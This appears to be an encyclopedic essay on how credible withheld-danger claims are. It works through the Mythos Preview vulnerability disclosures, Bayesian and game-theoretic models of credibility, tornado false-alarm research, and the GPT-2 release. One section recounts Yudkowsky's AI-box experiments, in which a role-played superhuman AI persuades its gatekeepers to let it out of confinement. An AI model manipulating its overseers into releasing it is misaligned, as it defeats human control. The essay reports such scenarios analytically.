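# Credibility of unverifiable claims about withheld dangerous findings

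## What outsiders cannot check when a finding is withheld

A withheld-finding claim is a public statement that a dangerous result or capability exists, made without the evidence needed to check it. People make such claims in computer security, biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence, usually because they say releasing the evidence would itself cause harm. Outsiders can decide how much to believe the claim, but they cannot examine the finding.

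On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company declined to release the model to the public. On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they could describe few of the flaws because over 99% had no patch yet and publishing the details would be irresponsible. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

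Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company normally publishes a system card for a new model, a report that describes the model's tests and risks. In April, outsiders could read a technical document of 245 pages, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The flaws were mostly zero-days, software vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. Security researchers usually handle a zero-day by coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets the usual deadline at 90 days. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits another 45 days before it publishes full technical details, so that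 users have time to install the fix.

### Five questions

A reader of the April announcement might want to know whether the flaws exist, whether they are as severe as stated, whether they are new, whether the model found them as described, and whether danger was the real reason for withholding information. Good evidence on one of these questions can leave the others as uncertain as before.

Outsiders cannot fully check whether withheld findings exist. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, short values computed from hidden documents, so that they could later show they had held those documents in April. They acknowledge in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty". Human review is better evidence. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws as of 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed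 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. But the firms had not reviewed about five in six of the candidates, and the reviewed ones are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that seem most serious.

When the details of a flaw are withheld, outsiders cannot check how severe it is, and even a real flaw may be minor. In the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real and only 62.4% high or critical. Someone who read "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" in April could not adjust for this. Severity also depends on test conditions. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model wrote 181 working exploits (programs that turn a flaw into an attack) for the Firefox browser, and noted in a footnote that these ran against a test version without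 the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines hostile code. Readers could weigh the number because of that footnote, but they have no such information about a flaw whose details are wholly secret.

Calling a flaw new can mean that nobody had reported it before, or that the ability to find such flaws is new. On the first claim, the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix, as true positives, so a flaw listed as "real" may already have been known. On the second, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, pointed to the security company Aisle, which replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models. He also warned that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack. Aisle could attempt the replication only on the examples Anthropic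 had published, and nobody outside could repeat it on the other 99%.

The method is even harder to check, because a report of a flaw looks much the same whether a model worked alone or an expert steered it throughout. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they put the target software in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, assigned separate copies of the model to separate files, and had another copy discard the trivial results. They said the model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first prompt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who found the human role and the test conditions unclear. The friend admitted to not having read all the write-ups, so the complaint may be partly unfair,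 but nobody without the model could rerun the procedure.

Method also includes the attempts that failed. The most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, came from a batch of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. The run that found it cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues gave both figures and warned that the smaller one makes sense only with hindsight. If they had published only the smaller figure, it would have been accurate but would have misled most readers about the cost.

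Outsiders also cannot check a company's motive, which no evidence about software can settle. *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, accepted that the company made a credible case but listed other reasons to hold the model back. Anthropic was short of computing power. The model was expensive to run, and those with access paid five times the price of its predecessor. Keeping it private would also deny competitors a look at it. None of these reasons rules out danger. A company may well have a dangerous model that it also lacks the resources to serve to everyone, and then outsiders, and possibly some insiders, cannot tell which consideration decided the matter.

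### Three kinds of withholding

Critics and defenders of Anthropic often argued past each other in April because "withholding" can refer to different things.

- **A model:** Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to roughly 50 organisations.
- **Technical details:** Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in a program that cloud providers use to keep customers apart, and did not name the program.
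- **The evidence for a risk judgement:** Anthropic did not publish how often the model, before any filtering, flagged sound code as vulnerable.

The reason for keeping technical details secret lapses once users have installed the patch. A developer can withhold a model for much longer, until it has safeguards it trusts or competitors have caught up. The false-alarm rate is different, since it is hard to see how an attacker could use it. In an essay with David Lie, Schneier (2026) described the announcement as largely the sort of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long asked for, but complained that the public had seen a highlight reel. These remarks are consistent, because the praise is for keeping dangerous details from attackers, while the complaint is about missing numbers such as the false-alarm rate, without which nobody can tell whether the showcased examples are typical.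 Schneier and Lie called for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures and for independent audits. They did not ask Anthropic to publish unpatched flaws or to open the model to everyone.

Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that confidentiality agreements also limited what organisations with access to the model could share, until Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. A company spokeswoman said the partners had asked for the agreements, which is plausible because few firms want to publicise their products' vulnerabilities. Whoever wanted them, the agreements left fewer informed people able to confirm or dispute the April claim.

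### Trust asymmetry

A trust asymmetry exists when the developer knows the evidence and outsiders can only decide whether to trust the developer. But the developer's knowledge can also be incomplete. By April, the contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and Carlini and colleagues said they could not state with certainty that the thousands of remaining flaws were as severe as the model rated them. They projected the total from the sample. Still, only the developer could open any file it liked and choose which ones to have checked.

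Secrecy limits skeptics as much as believers. An outsider can reasonably call a withheld finding unproven, but calling it false takes evidence that is usually withheld too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was something fishy about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also dismissed the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models as "just not true". A reader had a point in replying that he could not say so yet without the data whose absence he was complaining about. The Aisle result gave Schneier some ground for doubting that the published examples were beyond other models, but none for a verdict on thousands of flaws he had not seen. Marcus was more careful. He said that there was a lot he did not know, having had no access to the model, and he offered his view that things were probably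 not as bad as advertised as a bet.

### Who pays when a claim goes unchecked

If nobody can check a claim, or it turns out to be exaggerated, people may be less likely to believe later warnings from the same speaker or others like it. This loss of belief is the claim's credibility cost.

When outsiders cannot check a claim, the speaker bears some of the harm. In June 2026 Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one of them, Claude Fable 5, as a version for general use that does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. Such a limited release is reasonably consistent with the April warning, because Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class once it had better safeguards. It still looked bad to people who already had doubts. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*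 raises their question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if the model is so dangerous. The article finds the company's actions "quite understandable" but argues that the way Anthropic justifies them fuels the cynicism.

Doubt about one developer's claims can extend to other developers, including those who have said nothing untrue. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it would also keep a model from the general public, and Schneier's first reaction was to suppose that OpenAI wanted a share of the spotlight. Distrust can also pass between companies over many years. In 2019 OpenAI partly held back GPT-2 over fears that Understanding AI describes as overblown. Seven years later, a reader commenting on Marcus's essay held this against Anthropic, asking whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2.

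The greatest harm from an unverifiable warning may fall on people who ignore it when it is true. Carlini and colleagues urged organisations to install security updates much faster. A hospital that took the April announcement for advertising and kept to its old schedule would put itself and its patients at risk if the announcement was right. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already face a similar problem on a small scale. Anthropic's May update mentions a large number of low-quality bug reports written by AI, and a maintainer who has read fifty worthless reports has less time, and probably less patience, for a valid one.

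### The reason for secrecy and the complaint against it

The best argument for withholding details of a flaw is that they can help attackers exploit it before a fix exists. This argument would hold even if Anthropic had exaggerated everything else. Skilled people have always been able to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this used to take them days or weeks per flaw, and report that Mythos Preview did it unaided from a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that fixed it. The claim about Mythos Preview is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts Anthropic's word about its own model, but nobody has to trust Anthropic to accept that skilled people could already do this. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers. If it had published every report that day, attackers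 would have gained instructions for more than 4,000 flaws with no known fix.

Security researchers have long replied that attackers find secret flaws on their own and that software companies routinely patch only because publicity forces them to. Schneier made this argument in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, long before Mythos. Coordinated disclosure partly relies on the same reasoning, since its deadline keeps pressure on companies to patch. The argument is weaker for thousands of flaws in software that volunteers maintain, because publicity does little for volunteers who are already working as fast as possible. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

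The best complaint against withholding is that anyone can claim to have found something too dangerous to show, including someone who has found nothing. Marcus's friend made the point by imitating such a claim: here is a powerful model, and you can't evaluate it yourself. Anthropic partly answered the complaint in April by describing flaws that already had patches. It also promised to publish the hidden documents behind its hashes no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw, so doubters could check whether they appeared. This works for technical details because they stay secret only for a limited time. It helps much less with a false-alarm rate that no policy obliges a company to publish, and there is no withheld document that could later confirm the company's motives.

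## How much a listener should believe a claim that cannot be checked

A listener who can't examine a finding can still ask how often developers make such claims when they have found nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the answer into a degree of belief. If *D* means that a developer has a dangerous finding and *C* that it claims to have one, then

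$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(C \mid D)\,P(D) + P(C \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a dangerous finding. Suppose also that a developer with a finding has a 90% chance of announcing it, and that a developer without one has a 30% chance of making the same claim through error, wishful thinking or a desire for attention. Out of 100 such developers, 20 have a finding and 18 of them announce it. The other 80 have nothing, but 24 of them make the claim anyway. So 18 of the 42 claims are true, and the listener should think that a claim has about a 43% chance of being true.

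Now suppose past hype leads the listener to raise the 0.3 to 0.6. False claims rise from 24 to 48, true claims stay at 18, and belief falls from 43% to 27%. A developer with a real finding loses those 16 points even though its own behavior hasn't changed.

A reviewer who sees the evidence can restore most of the lost credibility. If the reviewer confirms true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, a listener should give a confirmed claim an 87% chance of being true without the hype and 77% with it. These figures depend heavily on how often the reviewer confirms false claims. If the developer chose which files to show and the reviewer therefore confirmed half of all false claims, the figure without hype would be only 57%.

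The starting point matters as much as the evidence:

| Belief before the claim | After the claim | After the claim, with past hype | After review | After review, with past hype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3% | 36% | 22% |
| 20% | 43% | 27% | 87% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 96% | 93% |

Two people can hear the same claim, reason correctly and still disagree because one of them already thought dangerous findings were rare. For a new kind of hazard, there is little evidence to show whose initial estimate is better.

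People don't need to believe a claim to act on it. If a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 20%. A hospital facing that ratio should hurry its security updates whether the chance is 43% or 27%. If the precaution costs a third of the loss, the hype changes the decision, because the hospital should then hurry at 43% but not at 27%.

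### Words, costs and records

The example takes the 0.9 and the 0.3 as given. Economists who study strategic communication ask why a speaker would make the claim in either case.

Cheap talk is a message that is no harder to send when it is false than when it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response to the message affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only a broad range that contains the truth.

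Suppose, for example, that a finding's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Outsiders want their response to match the severity, and the developer always wants a response 0.1 stronger than that. If outsiders took exact figures at face value, a developer with a finding of 0.5 would report 0.6. Outsiders would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. Two vague messages can still be informative, "minor" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above it. Outsiders respond with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose finding is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the developer wanted a response stronger by 0.25 or more, outsiders would learn nothing even from vague messages.

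According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything and be believed when the receiver wants the same thing, but talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Developers and the public are somewhere in between, since both want to prevent attacks but only the developer wins customers by seeming to have a powerful model. A listener can therefore reasonably treat "dangerous" as a broad category and ignore most of the adjectives around it.

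A costly signal is an action that is harder for a sender whose claim is false than for one whose claim is true. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't observe ability, and education takes less effort for able workers than for others. If the higher wage for graduates is worth the effort only to able workers, only they get degrees. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the workers learned nothing useful.

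For a withheld finding, the equivalent could be a promise to publish the hidden documents by a certain date. Suppose the developer gains 10 from the attention, loses 2 by keeping the promise if the documents exist, and loses 15 by failing in public if they don't. Only a developer with the documents benefits from promising. A large expense doesn't by itself make a claim more credible, because an expensive launch event costs the same whether the claim is true or false. People disagree about whether keeping a model off the market passes Spence's test.

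A speaker's reputation, built over time, can also give a listener some reason to believe a claim that cannot be checked. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considered how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. A speaker becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even a self-interested speaker has a reason to be reliable for a while. But Sobel also described situations in which the speaker benefits from exploiting that reputation to deceive. A good record is therefore weaker evidence when the stakes are much higher than they were when the speaker built it.

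A speaker's record is also useful only if somebody later finds out what was true. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) models a speaker who faces a succession of listeners, with an imperfect sign of what the speaker knew appearing at the end of each period. The speaker's hope of being believed later sustains their credibility now. Suppose an exaggeration gains the speaker 10 today but would lose them 40 through later disbelief if it were exposed. The speaker then benefits from exaggerating whenever the chance of exposure is below one in four. Exposure is fairly likely when the claim concerns a software flaw that the developer must describe once a patch exists. If the evidence will never come out, the prospect of later disbelief does not deter exaggeration, and a clean record may show only that nobody has caught the speaker.

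### What to make of missing evidence

Skeptics often say that a developer with real evidence would show it. A respectable argument for this view, known as unraveling, comes from Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable disclosure to them. It contrasts this kind of disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, with cheap talk.

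In a hypothetical market, sellers' products score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and each seller can prove its score for free. If buyers assume that a seller who doesn't disclose a score is average, at 50, then every seller above 50 discloses. The rest now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of a very low score.

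The argument fails when disclosure is harmful. A responsible developer with a working attack on hospital software shows nothing, just like a developer with no attack. Sellers with the best products disclose first, but a responsible developer may be least willing to show the strongest evidence, because publishing a more severe flaw does more harm.

It also fails when listeners can't tell whether the evidence exists, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose each seller has a 50% chance of having tested its product, and sellers that haven't can't prove it. Sellers with poor scores can then stay silent and pass as untested. The process stops at a cutoff of about 41. Sellers with lower scores stay silent, and buyers value silent products at about 41. If buyers know that 90% of sellers have run the test, the cutoff falls to 24. Listeners therefore judge silence more harshly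 when they are more certain that the evidence exists.

Listeners should judge each piece of missing evidence separately. A developer that withholds details of an unpatched flaw gives them almost no reason to doubt it, though it would give them some if the patch had been out for a year. Withholding a model's false-alarm rate is more suspicious, because attackers could hardly use that number. The developer can still hope outsiders will assume it never measured the rate. If they knew it had, they would have good reason to suspect the number was unflattering, although a company may also withhold such figures to keep them from competitors.

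### One developer's exaggeration and another's warning

Suppose half of all developers are careful and make a false claim with probability 0.3 when they have no finding, while the other half exaggerate and make one with probability 0.9. As before, any developer with a finding announces it with probability 0.9. A listener who could tell the two groups apart would give a careful developer's claim a 43% chance of being true. An exaggerator's claim would leave the listener's estimate at the original 20%, because exaggerators are equally likely to make a claim with or without a finding. A listener who can't tell them apart faces an average false-claim rate of 0.6 and gives every claim a 27% chance of being true, which is 16 points lower than if careful developers could be identified and seven points higher than if exaggerators could be.

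Knowing which company made each claim does not fully solve this if listeners think that companies in one industry behave alike. The reader who held GPT-2 against Anthropic knew that OpenAI had made the earlier claim. How much one exposed false claim should lower belief in another company's claim depends on what the listener already thought of the industry. If a listener considers it equally likely that the industry's false-claim rate is 0.3 or 0.6, one exposed false claim lowers their belief in another developer's claim only from 33% to 31%. If the listener was instead 90% sure that the rate was 0.05, and otherwise thought it was 0.6, their belief falls from 68% to 38%. People who already expect hype have little trust left to lose, so an exposed false claim reduces trust most among those who were inclined to believe.

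A developer that exaggerates gets all the attention, but listeners later disbelieve its competitors as well. It will therefore probably exaggerate more than is good for the industry, including itself. Careful developers gain the most from anything that lets listeners tell them from exaggerators, such as a reviewer or a publication deadline that exaggerators would avoid.

### What false alarms do to people who hear them

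All of this assumes that listeners revise their beliefs sensibly. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly with weather warnings, where false alarms are common. In 2004, about three in four American tornado warnings were not followed by a tornado in the warned county.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The ratio mattered about as much as how early the warning came, so the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

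Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, reported smaller figures from almost 21,000 tornadoes. When the affected state's false-alarm ratio over the previous 12 months was one standard deviation higher (about 12 percentage points), deaths were 10% higher and injuries 9% higher. That is still a substantial effect, but they inferred it from casualties without observing whether anybody ignored a warning. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of those caused half the deaths, so the estimate for deaths is based on rather few storms.

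For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. In the study's regression, a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with roughly 18% lower odds of doing so. But people's own impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings were false.

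This finding does not fit easily with the cry-wolf explanation. If false alarms change people's behaviour by teaching them to expect more false alarms, those expectations should predict what people do. People may learn from experience without being able to report what they have learned, or these counties may differ in some way the survey missed. Trainor and colleagues urged caution, and only 11% of the households in their sample responded.

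A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. It found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they had acted. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and the average ratio was close to 90%. With so many ratios near the maximum, an effect would have been hard to detect. Research on hurricanes is consistent with these results, since most people who evacuate unnecessarily evacuate again.

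Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms while holding everything else fixed. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. Depending on the student, a computer aid recommended salting once that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of its recommendations that were false alarms fell from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest. LeClerc analysed the results of 354 participants.

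Trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale as false alarms fell. But students followed the advice most at the middle thresholds, and at the 40% threshold their decisions matched it no more often than those of students who received no advice. At that threshold the aid gave no warning before 11 of the 18 freezes, and LeClerc suggested that these misses might have lowered compliance. Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

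Stating the probability of a freeze worked better. At the 20% threshold, it improved compliance and reduced the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), reached the same conclusion: very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, a slight reduction changed little, and probabilities helped. In an earlier experiment with the same task, students who saw the less accurate forecasts first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

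### From storms to rare hazards

The size of these effects does not transfer to claims about withheld findings, because no one can calculate a false-alarm ratio for such claims. The weather service issued around 3,500 tornado warnings a year in this period, and people usually found out within an hour whether a tornado had come. Claims to have found something too dangerous to show are rare and differ from one another, and years may pass before anybody learns whether one was true.

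False alarms can also be hard to define. *False alarms and close calls* argues that even for tornadoes, the usual measures misstate how many warnings were false. The problem is worse for software flaws, because when a warning succeeds, people install the patch and the attack never happens, which looks the same to an outsider as a false alarm.

Exaggeration probably also does more damage to a developer than to a forecaster because their motives differ. The weather service doesn't profit from its warnings. Even so, about 35% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause, and a few spoke of lies. Another 41% defined it as a reasonable warning that didn't come true. A company that profits from seeming powerful can expect fewer people to see its false alarms as reasonable. None of the studies tests how one company's exaggeration affects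 another, since all official tornado warnings come from the same service.

The results about probabilities are more likely to carry over to developers. If a developer gives a range for how many of its unreviewed findings are likely to be real, people have something to act on even if they don't fully trust the developer. That range is harder to estimate than the chance of a freeze, because a developer with a new kind of hazard has very few past predictions to check, while a weather forecaster has thousands. The problem of missed warnings probably carries over too, since a developer that warns less often to protect its credibility will sooner or later fail to warn of a real hazard.

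Fear of crying wolf can cause such failures. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, noted that officials facing floods and bushfires may play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message. In the illustrative example, a developer that says nothing has a 3% chance of having a dangerous finding. If developers with real findings announced them with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, that chance would rise to 15%, and a listener's belief in a claim would fall from 43% to 29%.

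## Early cases in AI research, from the AI-box experiments to GPT-2

AI researchers were asking people to believe claims they couldn't check long before any company had a model worth withholding. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept hearing that people could safely confine a superhuman AI to a sealed computer with only a text link to its makers. He thought the AI would persuade them to release it. In what he called the AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky played the AI in a private online chat while someone else played the gatekeeper, who had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse every request. The gatekeeper would win $10 in the first experiment and $20 in the second for keeping the AI confined, but both gatekeepers let it out.

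The players in the AI-box experiments announced the results but kept the transcripts secret. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that anyone who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced, and that secrecy made this harder to say. This, rather than danger, was the main reason. He added, perhaps half in jest, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

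Outsiders had some evidence of the outcome but none of the method. The rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards asked a gatekeeper who gave in to confirm it in a public message, digitally signed if possible. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky quoted a forum member who suspected that he either had faked the tests or was an evil genius with mind-control powers. A commenter on *About the AI box experiment* objected that everything rested on Yudkowsky's assurance that he was honest. Yudkowsky later disclosed that he had run three more experiments, with stakes in the thousands of dollars, and had won one and lost two.

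Even one win counts against the claim that no words could ever persuade a gatekeeper. But three wins in five games against hand-picked opponents don't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One reader, Hal Finney, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, which would have shown how resolute the gatekeeper was without revealing anything about the game.

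### MIRI stops publishing by default

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, the executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them. MIRI was looking for a theory of how to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Soares worried that such a theory might also help people build more powerful AI, in ways nobody could predict. He compared it to probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of programs that can. He also cited the time it took to write for outsiders, and researchers' reports that they thought more freely in meetings whose contents would stay private.

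Soares did not say that MIRI had found anything dangerous, so its nondisclosure policy wasn't quite a withheld-finding claim. He likened most of MIRI's current work to rambling and thought it of little practical use to others. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether MIRI was withholding something important or had no results. Soares expected the policy to make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support, and he accepted that drawback. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction so far to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the policy was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

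Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less progress than expected on this research. Soares said it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. An admission of failure is usually credible because it tends to lose an organisation support. MIRI probably had less to lose, since it was well funded and not running a fundraiser that winter. The admission also didn't settle whether the secrecy had been necessary, because research can fail at its own purpose and still contain ideas that would speed up AI.

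### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, often coherently for several paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It released a technical paper, a model about 8% of the size, and the code for generating text with it.

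OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible uses. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

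The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often remember OpenAI using about GPT-2, does not appear in the company's announcement. Journalists tended to leave out OpenAI's doubts. Six months after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) told readers that OpenAI had decided against releasing the model because it was so good at writing fake news. OpenAI was partly responsible for such coverage. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern who was broadly sympathetic to the company, pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that it had given journalists access to the model, evidently hoping they would write about it, and that some of the headlines were quite apocalyptic.

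Outsiders could check much more of the GPT-2 claim than of Yudkowsky's. OpenAI published test scores and hundreds of unselected samples, and stated how many attempts the model had needed for each showcased text. It estimated that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. Neither outsiders nor OpenAI knew whether people would misuse the full model.

### A split reception

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described two different reactions to the decision to withhold GPT-2. Many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a deliberate attempt to create hype, and complained that it made the work harder to replicate and verify. People in AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to start a norm for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The two groups were partly judging different things, since policy specialists could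 value the precedent whatever GPT-2 could do, while researchers who needed the model to check a result were immediately worse off.

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) disagreed with academics who called it unimportant, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. He agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but thought that showing what was possible mattered more than a new algorithm. He was sure people would use the technology maliciously.

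Howard nevertheless set out a case for releasing the model. He estimated that someone could train a copy in a month on ten rented servers for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding it would therefore give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, but would mostly stop people without $100,000 to spend. The actor he feared most, a foreign government trying to sway an election, could easily afford a copy, while the people who might build defences would have no model to study. He said he didn't know, when asked, whether OpenAI should release it.

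Lowe addressed the charge of hype. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so attention could bring it donations, and a story about dangerous AI would attract more coverage. On how outsiders could know that this wasn't the real motive, he wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." He believed OpenAI because he knew many of the people there, which was a good reason for him but didn't help his readers much. He also argued that the questions OpenAI had raised deserved an answer even if greed had prompted them.

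Some supporters saw publicity as one purpose of withholding the model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, wrote that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" and called it a good toy example for practising for harder cases. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he argued that refusing to release the model had more emotional force than promising to delay it. His political argument was reasonable, but in making it he conceded much of what the skeptics suspected. If people withhold a model partly for dramatic effect, listeners are right to treat the withholding as weaker evidence of danger.

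### Nine months of staged release

In May, OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each. It also shared the larger models privately with selected partners. The sizes below are OpenAI's later counts, which differ slightly from those in its first posts.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size |
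|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

CSET recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, but nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. That same month, two graduates did publish a recreation. One of them, Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

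So the delay lasted only about six months, and Howard's guess of at least a couple of months had been sensible. It depended partly on others' restraint. The start-up Hugging Face decided not to release the largest GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own text generator, Grover. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, praised OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

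OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University also tested part of the original worry by showing people news articles. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the result supports the claim that GPT-2 could help to deceive readers but is weaker evidence that it could do so cheaply at scale.

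### Did nothing happen?

There is only limited evidence that releasing GPT-2 did no harm. In its August report, OpenAI said it had found no attempts at malicious use, but the public had only just received a model half the full size. Even so, the usual lesson drawn from GPT-2 is that OpenAI warned of disaster, released the model anyway, and nothing happened. Critics of later warnings often cite it as the start of a marketing pattern.

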